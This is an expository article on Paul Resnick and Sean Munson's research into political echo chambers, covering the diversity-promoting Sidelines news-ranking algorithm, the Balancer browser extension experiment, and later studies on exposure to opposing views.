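# Paul Resnick's research on exposure to diverse political views

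## Why did Resnick study whether people meet opposing political views online?

Paul Resnick is a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information and a pioneer of recommender systems, software that uses many people's ratings to predict what each of them will like. From 2004 onward he also studied political news on the Internet. He wanted to know whether people encounter views they disagree with online, and whether different software could lead them to encounter more. His main collaborator, Sean Munson, had been a political blogger and by 2013 was an assistant professor at the University of Washington. Munson is the first author of the three main empirical papers from this research and implemented the browser extension tested in the last one.

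Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose information that supports their beliefs over information that challenges them. In *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013) trace the idea to work from the 1940s and connect it with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something contradicts what they believe. People are more willing to look at opposing views when they are curious about a topic, when they expect the information to be useful, or when they feel that fairness requires it.

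An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, whether by choice or through software. Eli Pariser, an activist and entrepreneur, coined the term filter bubble in a 2011 book for the narrowed view that results when software personalises what people see without their noticing. The terms differ in who does the filtering and whether the reader knows about it. A reader who bookmarks only conservative sites knows she has filtered what she reads, while one whose search engine ranks conservative sites first for her may think she sees what everyone sees. Resnick, Garrett and colleagues (2013) stress in *Bursting Your (Filter) Bubble* that the second kind of reader does not know what she is missing, or even that other people get something different. Both readers may end up with the same articles, but a designer could help the second just by showing her what the software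 left out, whereas the first has already rejected that material.

### The case for exposure

Munson and colleagues give three reasons for wanting people to meet opposing views. One comes from political theorists who hold that a healthy democracy depends on citizens arguing with each other, which they cannot do if each side hears only itself. Another part of this argument is that people who discuss politics only with allies tend to become more extreme in their views. Barberá (2020), in *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization*, describes two mechanisms: a like-minded group has a smaller pool of arguments to draw on, and its members voice the popular opinion to win each other's approval.

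Another reason is that people normally give up a false belief only after they encounter something that contradicts it. Munson and colleagues add that groups solve problems better when they consider a range of opinions.

The reason that gets the least attention elsewhere is that exposure to opposing views may help people accept losing. People, especially those in the minority, tend to overestimate how much of the public shares their views. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. If a voter believes that most of the country agrees with her and then her side loses, she might blame a conspiracy. Had she known how many people disagreed with her, she would have been disappointed but not puzzled, and she might have accepted the result as legitimate. This argument requires less than the other two, since a good opinion poll might show her this as well as a column by an opponent would.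 Munson and colleagues also admit that knowing this may not help, because someone who learns that her view is unpopular can still decide that the majority is defective in some way.

All three arguments treat exposure as necessary for a good outcome but leave open whether it is enough. Resnick and colleagues also concede that people who use like-minded media take part in politics at higher rates. A reader who gets an even mix of news might therefore be better informed about her opponents but less likely to participate.

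### The end of the accidental audience

Selective exposure mattered less in the broadcast era because people had few sources to choose from. Viewers choose among sources more than among individual items, and most will put up with some disagreeable material if every available channel carries it. Many Americans, whom researchers call the inadvertent audience, saw the evening news only because they had left the television on after another programme. According to figures that Munson and colleagues cite, nearly half of Americans watched one of three broadcast news programmes in 1970, and about ten percent did by 2007.

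The Internet looked likely to end this. In *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte had celebrated the prospect of a "Daily Me", a news service tailored to one reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein saw it as a threat, arguing in a 2001 book that democracy depends on unplanned encounters and that people who can choose everything they see will restrict themselves to their own side. Sunstein worried mostly that readers would filter out opposing views on purpose. Ten years later, Pariser worried in his book that software would do it for them.

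Resnick's work on the question goes back to a telephone survey of 1,510 American adults in the summer of 2004, reported in *The internet and democratic debate* (Horrigan, Garrett and Resnick, 2004). Interviewers read out eight statements about the presidential candidates, four favourable to George W. Bush and four to John Kerry, and asked which ones the respondent had heard. They did not ask directly whether people avoided opposing views, because few would admit it. Respondents had heard an average of 5.2 statements. Internet users had heard more than non-users, including more of the arguments against their own candidate, even when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and interest in politics.

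Horrigan and colleagues sorted the respondents who had a preferred candidate into four groups. The largest group, 43 percent, had heard many arguments on both sides. Another 29 percent knew the case for their own candidate but little of the case against, the pattern Sunstein had predicted for everybody. About 21 percent had heard few arguments of any kind, and 8 percent knew the opponent's case better than their own. Asked about their taste in news, 18 percent of respondents said they preferred sources that challenged their views, and about a quarter preferred sources that matched them.

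Having heard an argument is a weak test of exposure to opposing views. In the web edition of the report (Pew Research Center, 2004), the researchers acknowledge that some Kerry supporters may have learned the arguments for Bush from pro-Kerry blogs that were criticizing those arguments. They thought even this might have some value, but it is hardly the kind of exposure deliberative theorists have in mind, and a survey like this cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

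### From surveys to behaviour

R. Kelly Garrett, a doctoral candidate at Michigan when he worked on the 2004 survey, next tried to observe people choosing what to read. For *Echo chambers online?* (Garrett, 2009), he recruited 727 readers of two partisan news sites in early 2005, 358 from the left-wing AlterNet and 369 from the right-wing WorldNetDaily. Each picked an issue (gay marriage, social security reform or civil liberties) and saw headlines and short excerpts for five current stories about it. They ticked the ones they wanted to read, then rated all five on scales from 2 to 10 for how much they expected each story to support their opinion and how much they expected it to challenge their opinion. They then had 15 minutes to open stories they had ticked, while the software timed them.

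Expected support for their views attracted these readers much more than expected challenge put them off. Each extra point of expected support raised the odds of a reader ticking a story by about 28 percent (a logistic regression coefficient of .25). Each extra point of expected challenge lowered the odds by about 6 percent (a coefficient of −.06), which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Once they opened a story, readers spent roughly 9 percent longer on it for each point of challenge they reported finding. Garrett cautions that a reader may linger over an opposing article to look for flaws in it.

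Three-fifths of the participants called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share. This makes the result more persuasive in one respect, because strong partisans should be the most likely to avoid challenging items (news or opinion items that oppose the reader's political view). But half of the original volunteers never finished, and people who know that a researcher is recording their choices may choose more broadly than they do at home. Garrett also saw that the comforting result could fail if a news service guessed its readers' politics and dropped everything else, because readers want support for their own views more than they want to see the other side.

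A National Science Foundation grant to study the design of news services paid for much of Resnick's later work. It gave the University of Michigan $515,312 for a project called Balance, which ran from September 2009 to August 2014. The project focused on news aggregators, sites such as Digg, Reddit or Google News that select and list stories from many sources, for example by counting readers' votes or links. These sites can crowd out opposing views even if no reader wants to avoid disagreement. If 60 percent of a site's voters are liberal and everyone votes for stories they like, liberal stories can fill the front page, leaving almost nothing for the conservative 40 percent.

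Under the grant, the researchers planned to define what makes a set of stories diverse and to write algorithms that would select for both diversity and popularity. They would then test how the resulting selections affected people's willingness to use the site, the opinions they encountered there, and the arguments they knew on an issue.

While that project was under way, two economists measured how divided online audiences were. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) borrowed an index from research on racial segregation. They calculated the conservative share of each outlet's audience, leaving out people who called themselves middle of the road. A person's "conservative exposure" is the average of that share over the outlets she visits. The isolation index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals. It would be 100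 if conservatives read only foxnews.com and liberals read only nytimes.com, and 0 if everyone got all their news from the same site.

For online news in 2009, the conservative average was 60.6 percent and the liberal average was 53.1 percent, so the index was 7.5. The table compares this with the other settings. Most of its figures come from Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2010 working paper, but those for magazines and local newspapers are later revisions from a summary on the Benton Institute's website.

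| Setting | Isolation index (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| **Online news** | **7.5** |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Work | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Online news was therefore more segregated than most offline news, but far less segregated than the networks of people Americans talk to. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain the low figure by noting that a few fairly centrist sites took most of the traffic and that people with extreme tastes read widely. For example, visitors to rushlimbaugh.com, a conservative radio host's site, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have also visited nytimes.com.

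The table's comparison with face-to-face life is less exact than it looks, because the economists measured politics differently for news than for friends and family. For news, they used people's descriptions of their own politics. For friends and family, they used respondents' counts of acquaintances who they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative, which leaves out anyone with mild views or who keeps their views private. The gap is wide enough that it would probably remain with a better measure, but its exact size is not very reliable. The index also describes who visits a site, which is only a rough guide to what any one visitor reads there.

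These findings contradicted the most alarming version of Sunstein's prediction. They also made Resnick optimistic about design, because an aggregator that added challenging items would have lost its readers if most people had been avoiding disagreement. In *Resisting Political Fragmentation on the Internet*, Garrett and Resnick (2011) argue that because people's aversion to disagreement is weak, designers could build tools to encourage more varied reading. However, an experiment by Munson and Resnick had already found that only some readers like a mixture of views.

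### How isolated are news diets now?

Researchers still disagree about how common echo chambers are, and much of the disagreement comes from what they count. In *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 129 studies and found that they differed in how they measured echo chambers and in which regions and platforms they covered. For example, in studies of Twitter that Barberá reviews, close to 75 percent of political retweets passed between users with similar views, which looks like an echo chamber. Yet about a third of the tweets that politically interested users could have seen came from users with opposing views.

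Studies of a person's whole news diet are a better guide, because one partisan feed does not isolate somebody who also watches the BBC. These studies mostly find that few people are in echo chambers. A 2022 literature review, the Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, estimates that 6 to 8 percent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. It also describes a survey of seven countries, where the figure was around 5 percent in most and above 10 percent only in the United States. In all seven, far more people regularly read no online news than were in echo chambers.

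The same review finds no support for the filter bubble hypothesis, because search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more varied news than they would find on their own. Newer software may have a similar effect. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), based on an experiment at *The Washington Post*, reports that generative AI search diversified readers' collective attention and increased their consumption of shared information.

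In the United States, television news audiences now seem more politically isolated than online ones. Berger (2022) reports a study by Duncan Watts and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania in which 17 percent of Americans got their television news from partisan sources, compared with 4 percent online. The online figure covers only desktop browsing, so including phones could raise or lower it. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, find that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that few viewers who share their channel's politics also watch the other side's channels.

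## Which stories should a news site show, and do readers want opposing views among them?

On a site that ranks stories by votes, the majority's favorite stories can crowd out everyone else's. The National Science Foundation's summary of the Balance project calls this a "tyranny of the majority" and suggests that methods for preventing it could also be useful in search engines, or when an audience votes on which questions to ask a public official.

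In *Sidelines*, Munson, Zhou and Resnick (2009) offered three ways to measure how well a list of stories serves the people who voted, and an algorithm meant to do better than counting votes.

Inclusion is the share of voters who find at least one story they voted for on the list. Non-alienation also depends on how high that story ranks, since a voter whose only story is in tenth place may feel that the site is not for her. Proportional representation measures how closely each group's share of the stories matches its share of the voters. If conservatives make up 40 percent of the voters, about 40 percent of the stories should be ones they backed. A site can calculate inclusion and non-alienation from votes alone, but it also has to know its voters' politics to calculate proportional representation.

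### The Sidelines algorithm

The algorithm picks one story at a time, starting with the one that has the most votes. After each pick, it ignores all votes from the people who voted for that story for a set number of turns. The next pick is the remaining story with the most votes that still count. This continues until the list is full.

Suppose seven people vote on five stories, and a news site has room for three. Four of them vote for stories a1, a2 and a3, and the other three vote for b1 and b2. If the site shows the stories with the most votes, it shows a1, a2 and a3, and three of the seven voters see nothing they voted for.

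Now suppose that voters sit out one turn after a story they backed gets in. The first pick is still a1. Its four supporters sit out the second turn, so only the b-voters count, and b1 wins with three votes. In the third turn the b-voters sit out, the a-voters return, and a2 wins. All seven voters now have a story on the list, and the list is only slightly less popular, with 11 total votes instead of 12.

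The table scores both lists and a third with the Sidelines stories in a different order. A voter's non-alienation score is the position of the highest-ranked story she backed, or 4 if she backed none of the stories on the list, so a lower average is better.

| List | Voters with at least one story | Average position of a voter's highest story | Share of stories backed by the majority (57% of voters) |
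|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 (vote counting) | 4 of 7 | 2.29 | 100% |
| a1, a2, b1 | 7 of 7 | 1.86 | 67% |
| a1, b1, a2 (Sidelines) | 7 of 7 | 1.43 | 67% |

Making voters sit out turns after a story they voted for wins does not always make a list more proportional. If nine people voted for all of one side's stories and one person voted for all of the other's, a one-turn rule would alternate between the sides and give the lone voter half the page. In practice, most people in the majority will usually not have voted for the story that just won, so they stay in the count and can win the next turn too.

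The algorithm has the advantage that nobody has to label a story or a voter as liberal or conservative. But as a result, the variety it produces may not be political. For example, if the voters left in the count are mostly football fans, the next story will be about football.

A rule that helps small groups will also help some that a site doesn't want to help, such as thirty people who agree to vote for an advertisement. They have little chance against thousands of ordinary users, but a better one while many of those users' votes aren't being counted. Voters could also learn to withhold votes from popular stories they are sure will win anyway, so that their votes still count toward the next pick. Resnick and colleagues mention his separate project on making recommender systems resistant to manipulation by tracking raters' reputations. An aggregator that used Sidelines might well need something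 similar.

Munson and colleagues ran the Sidelines algorithm on Digg users' votes and on links from a panel of political blogs, treating each link as a vote. In both cases, its lists had higher inclusion and lower alienation than lists of the most popular items, roughly as expected from an algorithm designed to spread stories among voters. Sidelines also improved proportional representation on the blog data, where the researchers knew the blogs' political preferences. That result is more informative because the algorithm uses no information about politics.

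They then ran an online experiment in which people read lists built from the blog links. Readers were more likely to find something that challenged their views in a Sidelines list than in a list of the most popular items. This is a modest test, since a list needs only one challenging item to pass and a reader can notice an item without reading it. Links are also an imperfect measure of support, because a liberal blogger who links to a conservative column to attack it is counted as voting for it.

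### Guaranteeing a place

More recent work guarantees minorities some representation, which earlier methods did not. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) deals with comment sections, where platforms increasingly use software to rank civil comments above hostile ones. Such ranking can bury legitimate opinions along with the abuse. The paper proposes that rankings satisfy justified representation, a condition from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. If n people vote and the list has k places, any group of at least n/k voters who all support the same item must include at least one person who supports something on the list.

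In the seven-voter example, n/k is 7/3, or about 2.3. The three b-voters form a large enough group and agree on b1, so the list a1, a2, a3 breaks the condition and the Sidelines list meets it.

Sidelines will not always meet this condition, though. Suppose 100 voters form blocs of 40, 35 and 25, each bloc votes together, and the list has four places. Under a one-turn rule, the two larger blocs alternate and the bloc of 25 gets nothing, even though it is exactly the size the condition protects (100/4). A two-turn rule would give the small bloc the third place.

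If voters instead sat out the rest of the selection once a story they supported was picked, the list would always meet the condition. Suppose a group of n/k voters who all supported the same story were still waiting after all k picks. Their story was available at every turn, so each story chosen over it must have had at least n/k waiting supporters. The k picks would then have satisfied all n voters, so no such group could exist.

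A site that does this may have places left over after everyone has something, and it can fill those however it likes. This helps explain why the condition need not interfere much with the site's other goals. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* reports that enforcing the condition when ranking comments brought in more diverse viewpoints and was compatible with other goals.

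The condition protects groups of voters, but a site could instead look at the opinions in the articles. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposes a score based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score is zero when each opinion's share of the list matches its share of all the articles the site could have shown. A site can also aim to give every opinion equal space, or to give rarer ones extra space, and the choice depends on what one thinks democracy requires. If one of two opinions appears in 5 percent of the available articles, a list of 20 would include it once under the proportional target and ten times under the equal one. Such scores also require correctly identifying the opinion each article expresses. Sidelines avoids this difficulty by using only votes.

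### Readers who like a mixture and readers who do not

Putting challenging items on a page helps little if readers leave for another site. In *Designing interfaces for presentation of opinion diversity*, Munson, Zhou and Resnick (2009) discussed users' reactions to a pilot that selected items for diversity as well as popularity, and planned research on how to present the results. Munson and Resnick (2010) published an experiment on presentation in *Presenting Diverse Political Opinions*.

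In their online experiment, Munson and Resnick looked at how readers' satisfaction with a list of political opinion items depended on how many of the items supported their views and how many challenged them. They then tested whether highlighting the agreeable items or putting them at the top made readers more satisfied with lists that had fewer of them.

Some readers were most satisfied with a list that had no challenging items, which is what the usual account of selective exposure predicts for everyone. Munson and Resnick called these readers challenge-averse. Others, whom they called diversity-seeking, preferred a list with some challenging items to one that was entirely agreeable.

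This complicates Garrett's earlier finding that the prospect of disagreement barely put readers off. An average effect close to zero could mean that nobody minds challenging items much, or that some readers dislike them while others want them. If each challenging item lowered satisfaction by one point for half of a site's readers and raised it by one point for the other half, the average effect would be zero, and a designer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the mix of items did not matter.

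Neither device solved the problem for challenge-averse readers. Highlighting appeared to make their satisfaction with mostly agreeable lists more extreme, but it did not raise their satisfaction overall. A likely reason is that highlighting only makes the mix of items easier to see, without adding agreeable ones. That may please readers whose lists are already mostly agreeable, but highlighting was meant to help with lists that had few agreeable items, and it makes the shortage in those lists more obvious.

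Listing agreeable items first appeared to make challenge-averse readers less satisfied. This may be because people remember best what they saw last, which psychologists call the recency effect. Someone who reads the whole list finishes with the challenging items and rates the list with those fresh in her mind. Munson and Resnick cite research on recency and on when people decide to stop searching. The research on stopping bears on whether the result would hold on a real site, because a participant who has to rate a list has a reason to read to the end, whereas a visitor to a news site may read three headlines and leave. For that visitor, putting agreeable items first might work as intended, but only because she would never reach the challenging ones.

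A site could respond by giving each reader the mixture she likes. This would probably satisfy both kinds of reader, but it would show the fewest challenging stories to the people most inclined to avoid them, which is close to what Pariser feared. Resnick and colleagues suggest a compromise that holds challenging stories to a higher standard of quality, so the best of them still appear. For example, a site might show a conservative reader any conservative story with 50 votes but a liberal story only if it had 100. The suggestion relies on evidence that people who prefer like-minded media will accept a challenging story if it offers something else they value.

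Other kinds of presentation may work better than highlighting. Park and colleagues built NewsCube, a system that groups articles about the same event by the aspect they emphasise. In a laboratory experiment described by Munson and colleagues, people using NewsCube read more stories and explored more aspects of each topic than people using Google News or a version with random groups. But NewsCube grouped articles by differences in their wording, so a reader could explore several aspects of a story without reading the other side's opinion of it.

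### Does the same reader always want the same thing?

In *Why Individuals Seek Diverse Opinions (or Why They Don't)*, An, Quercia and Crowcroft (2013) examined the idea of reader types in a survey of 60 people. Their three types distinguish readers who want support from readers who want to avoid challenge. Readers who want support look for items they agree with but don't mind seeing challenging ones beside them. The respondents differed in how much they valued diverse opinions.

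A survey of 60 people is too small to estimate precisely how common each type is. Even with a random sample, the margin of error for a share near 50% would be about 13 percentage points. People may also like to think of themselves as open-minded and so overstate their interest in opposing views when asked.

Interviews by An, Quercia and Crowcroft suggested that the same person wants diverse opinions at some times and not at others, depending on the strength of her convictions, her mood and who she is with. If so, being "challenge-averse" may be more a temporary state than a fixed trait, and a site that gave each reader a permanent setting after one questionnaire would often get it wrong.

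In *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions*, Liao (2016) varied some of these circumstances in experiments. One experiment compared topics that participants cared about with topics they did not, and added to some pages an image meant to make the issue feel threatening. One topic was whether violent video games make young people more violent. Other experiments tested labels that showed a commenter's position on an issue or level of expertise. Liao concluded that what people choose to read depends on both the person and the situation, and recommended designs that adapt to both. Such designs are harder to make than ones that only sort readers into types, and even sorting is difficult. In the 2013 field study of Munson's browser extension, researchers could not predict which readers would respond to feedback.

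Readers' stated preferences also may not be a reliable guide to what they will read. Gallup and the Knight Foundation, an American charity that funds journalism, built an experimental news aggregator called NewsLens and recorded how people used it around the 2020 election. According to the Knight Foundation (2021), the data contradicted the common belief that Americans get their news in partisan echo chambers. But NewsLens showed its users a range of stories, which a page ranked by popularity may not do. The finding therefore supports changing what sites select, but it is weaker evidence about what people see on the sites they normally use.

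*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) describes software that reorders recommendations so that articles on a topic approach it from different angles. The researchers tested it with more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news platform, and found that users were willing to read the more varied recommendations. The way the site presented an article also affected whether people read it. This is compatible with the 2010 result, because presentation can change which articles people open without making them any happier with the list as a whole.

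Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan found in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* that people pay attention to a wider range of political content than they engage with. Votes on Digg and links from blogs are forms of engagement, so an aggregator that uses them to choose stories may underestimate how varied a selection its readers would look at. Sidelines can correct for who is voting, but because it uses the same votes, it can't account for stories that people read but never vote on.

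## Can feedback on their own reading lead people to balance it?

Sidelines changes the list of stories a site shows to everyone. In their 2013 study, Munson and colleagues instead showed each reader the political lean of what she had been reading, without changing the news itself. Their browser extension, Balancer, was a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing any option. They suspected that many people agree in principle that they should read both sides but don't realise how one-sided their own reading is. In a 2012 University of Washington press release, *Browser plugin helps people balance their political news reading habits*, Munson says he was surprised by how slanted his own reading was when he tested the tool.

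### A false start on Digg and Reddit

The first version, for the Firefox browser, worked only on Digg and Reddit. It recorded which news stories people opened from those sites and was meant to take each participant through stages with different kinds of feedback. In autumn 2011, 178 people installed it. The median participant opened 0.4 stories a day, and after three months only six people had read enough to complete the stages.

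Munson and colleagues thought that users of these sites might be content to skim the summaries or get most of their political news elsewhere, so a second version had to cover much more of a person's reading. Sending all of a participant's Internet traffic through their own server would have covered phones too, but another team had needed to rent a dedicated server for only 46 participants. Munson and colleagues chose an extension for Google's Chrome browser, which could read the browser's history but missed reading on phones, in apps and in printed newspapers.

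They also had to change how they judged the politics of what people read. In the first attempt, they could pay online workers to classify each article because Digg and Reddit users had already narrowed down the stories. That was too slow for the full browsing histories of hundreds of people, so they mostly scored whole websites or sections of them.

### The tightrope walker and the balance score

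Balancer's feedback was a cartoon of a tightrope walker holding a pole with a red block on one end and a blue block on the other. In American politics, red stands for conservatives and blue for liberals. The pole was level if a person's reading was balanced. As the reading became lopsided, the pole tilted and the walker looked increasingly distressed. A small version stayed visible in the browser window, and clicking it opened a larger one.

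Munson and colleagues wanted to communicate a norm that would appeal to readers' sense of fairness. A bar chart could have shown the same counts, but not what to aim for. They cite research on household energy use, in which telling people how they compare with similar homes can backfire with those who are already doing well, but adding a happy or sad face prevents this. It would also serve their purpose if some people just treated keeping the walker upright as a game.

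The site scores came from three sources: Gentzkow and Shapiro's audience data, which sites liberal and conservative blogs tend to link to, and votes on Digg. Munson and colleagues put all three on a scale from −1 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal) and averaged the scores for sites that appeared in more than one source. For example, *National Review* scored −0.81, Fox News −0.77, CNN −0.01 and Think Progress 0.89. According to the University of Washington, the list covered more than 10,000 sites and sections of sites, and Balancer also tried to classify individual columnists on a few popular sites.

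To get a person's balance score for a given period, Balancer averaged the scores of the sites she had visited, counting each visit, and rescaled the result:

balance score = 6 × (average site score + 1)

This formula is a reconstruction, but it reproduces the changes that Munson and colleagues calculate for typical readers. A score of 6 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal. Balancer had eleven drawings of the walker, so it treated scores below 1 as 1 and scores above 11 as 11.

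A reader who visits Think Progress three times and CNN once has an average of 0.665 and a balance score of about 10. If she then visits Fox News once, her average drops to 0.378 and her score to about 8.3.

She could also lower her score by reading more neutral news or less news from her own side, so the balance score doesn't show whether someone has seen any challenging items.

### How the study worked

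When people installed Balancer, it sent the researchers a record of their visits to the listed news sites over the previous month. They then filled in a questionnaire about their age, gender, politics and personality. The treatment group saw the tightrope walker straight away, while the control group saw a countdown and had to wait 28 days for it.

A control group was necessary because joining a study about balanced reading might change what people read even if they never see feedback. A big news story that one side covers more than the other could also shift everyone's scores. Munson and colleagues do not say that they assigned people to the two groups at random. If early volunteers had gone into the feedback group and later ones into the control group, for example, the 2012 presidential election could have affected the groups differently.

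By 18 November 2012, twelve days after the election, 990 people had completed the questionnaire. They included 736 men and 181 women, and the average age was about 37. Their average political position was 2.89 on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative). Participants were unpaid and found Balancer through advertisements, the researchers' own pages and press coverage. Munson and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because people who install such a tool voluntarily are the ones who would use it in real life. But these people were presumably more interested in balanced reading than most, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a browser showed the walker to everyone.

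Before anyone got feedback, conservatives in the sample read less news from their own side than liberals did from theirs. Many of the outlets that publicised Balancer had left-leaning audiences, so the conservatives who heard about it probably already read non-conservative outlets.

### What changed

Munson and colleagues grouped participants by their balance scores before installation and compared the 28 days after installation with the 28 days before it. The group sizes in the table are inferred from the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests.

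| Reading before installation | People | Average change without feedback | Average change with feedback | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning (6.5 or higher) | 602 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.015 |
| Balanced (between 5.5 and 6.5) | 105 | +0.16 | −0.02 | 0.218 |
| Right-leaning (below 5.5) | 42 | +0.83 | +0.99 | 0.67 |

Left-leaning readers who got feedback moved 0.13 points further toward the centre than those who didn't, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.23. The median left-leaning reader started at 7.30 and made about 187 visits to listed sites every four weeks. For her, a shift of 0.13 equals four extra visits a month to a strongly conservative site or 20 to a neutral one. She could also get the same shift, according to the reconstructed formula, from six fewer visits to Think Progress without reading anything new.

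Readers with balanced habits didn't change significantly. The researchers expected this because the walker was already showing these readers that they were doing well.

Right-leaning readers who got feedback moved almost a full point toward the centre, but those who got no feedback moved nearly as far. Without that control group, the feedback would have looked like a great success. Part of the shift is probably regression to the mean, because some of these people had just had an unusually conservative month and would have drifted back anyway. With only 42 people, the difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.9.

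In their abstract, Munson and colleagues describe the effect as one to two extra visits a week to opposing sites, or five to ten to centrist ones. The lower figures match those for left-leaning readers, which were four extra visits a month to opposing sites or 20 to centrist ones. The upper figures match their calculation for the median right-leaning reader, who would have needed about seven extra visits a month to a strongly liberal site or 40 to a neutral one. The difference among right-leaning readers was far from significant, so the evidence supports only the lower figures.

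Even among left-leaning readers, most people hardly changed. Munson and colleagues report that a number of outliers in the treatment group visited more conservative sites, and these people probably account for much of the average effect. The researchers had hoped to tell diversity-seeking readers from challenge-averse ones, but they couldn't, because personality, ideology, age and gender didn't help predict who would respond.

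The measurements were also rough. Visiting a site doesn't necessarily mean reading it, and a liberal column on a conservative site usually counted as conservative. A score near zero could mean a site published moderate opinions, opinions from both sides, or plain reporting. Participants may also have moved some of their reading to their phones, where Balancer couldn't track it. 28 days is short enough that people may have been responding to the novelty of the cartoon.

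Besides giving feedback, Balancer recommended neutral sites and sites from the other side when a person's weekly score fell below 5 or rose above 7. The control group got neither the walker nor the recommendations, so the study can't show which of them made the difference.

### Other ways to give feedback

Munson and colleagues regarded the tightrope walker as one design among many. A tool can give people information before they choose an article, while they are reading it, or afterwards, as Balancer did. The researchers expected information given before the choice to influence it most. Feedback afterwards can reveal a pattern that a reader would never notice from individual articles, so they suggested combining the two. For example, a weekly summary might show someone that she reads almost nothing conservative, and labels on headlines could then help her find conservative articles.

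Designers also have to decide what to tell people. The simplest option is to describe what someone has read, perhaps alongside what her friends have read. A tool could also recommend articles, add a norm (as the walker did), or let her set a goal and track her progress. Research suggests that goals work best when they are specific and difficult but achievable.

Some of their ideas involved other people. Liberals and conservatives could pair up and agree to read articles the other side favours. A commenter's picture on a news site could show how balanced her reading is. That might give her a reason to care about balance, but it might also lead her to open articles she doesn't intend to read.

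### Later tests

Several researchers have since tried these options. In *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I*, Gillani, Yuan and colleagues (2018) separated feedback from recommendations in a small experiment on Twitter. Participants explored a map of about 900 politically active accounts, guessed which one was theirs, and then saw their true position and a score for how politically mixed their connections were. Each participant was randomly assigned a map with grey dots, a map with dots coloured by ideology, or the coloured map plus up to five accounts to follow that would make their connections more mixed.

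People who saw the coloured map without recommendations became more convinced that their connections shared their politics. Three weeks later, though, the accounts they followed were slightly less mixed than those of people who had seen the grey map. People who got recommendations followed a slightly more mixed set after one week, but that difference had disappeared by the second. All these changes were less than one percent of the starting level. None of the three versions had a detectable effect when compared with 81 Twitter users whom the researchers never contacted. Only 53 participants finished both questionnaires, and the typical session lasted less than six minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about a tool that people see every day.

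Comparing people's reading with that of others may also encourage balance. In *Breaking Political Filter Bubbles via Social Comparison*, Eslami, Soliman and Karahalios (2024) showed nine Twitter users how the slant of their feeds compared with that of the top search results on the same topics. At first, seven of the nine did not want to change how much they read from the other party. Afterwards, five said in interviews that they would like to. The researchers didn't track what these people went on to read, so the study doesn't show whether they changed their habits.

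*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2021 in which 102 people each rated 30 political articles chosen by a recommender system. Half could also see the political leanings the system had inferred for them on eleven topics, and could change these with sliders.

The sliders moved recommendations toward the political centre on average, and people who started with fairly or very partisan recommendations made them much less partisan. But political diversity fell about as much with the sliders (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) as without them (0.16). Someone who moves a slider from the far left to the centre swaps a page of left-wing articles for a page of centrist ones, and may still see almost nothing from the right. A person's Balancer score could also drop while they still read almost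 nothing from the other side. In the Balancer study's regression on people who got feedback, ideology made no significant difference, although Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that liberals and conservatives respond differently to feedback.

If timing were the main problem, labels that people see before they click should work better. Aslett, Guess and colleagues placed ratings of news sources in people's social media feeds and search results and found little effect on average (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). These labels rated credibility, not political slant, so the study is only indirect evidence about feedback like Balancer's.

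The best evidence on why Balancer might have worked comes from *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026), a field experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users in early 2025. Some participants got a menu of popular news pages from across the political spectrum, which they could follow with one click, along with a list of pages they already followed and could drop. Others got the menu with information about either the slant or the reliability of each outlet. One group got only the reliability information, and a control group got nothing.

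Most of the change came from the menu. Without any new information or encouragement, 71 percent of people who saw it changed at least one page they followed. They added an average of 1.90 pages, compared with 0.09 for people who got reliability information alone. In all three menu groups, the pages people followed became less slanted by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, and adding information about slant barely changed the effect. The share of pages from the other side more than tripled, so people weren't just moving to the centre.

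This makes it plausible that Balancer's recommendations had more effect than its tightrope walker. It isn't a direct test, because no group got information about slant without the menu. But the Facebook users already had a fairly good idea of how slanted their pages were (the correlation between their guesses and the truth was 0.61), so they had less to learn from feedback about slant than Munson and colleagues had supposed. They also said they wanted less partisan pages than they had, which supports the idea that many people accept balance as a goal, but they seem to have lacked an easy opportunity to act on it.

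Another advantage of the menu over Balancer was that people had to decide only once. After following a page, they kept seeing its stories, whereas Balancer's users had to choose to visit another site each time. Four weeks later, participants had dropped only 5 percent of the pages they had added. Among those who let the researchers track their desktop browsing, following a page because of the experiment raised the chance of visiting that outlet's website in the next month by about 11 percentage points, more than doubling it.

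Braghieri and colleagues had too few of these participants to tell whether their overall browsing became more balanced, which is what Munson and colleagues had measured. They also didn't design the experiment to detect changes in political attitudes, so it can't show whether following pages from the other side changed what participants thought of people on that side.

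## Is exposure to opposing views enough?

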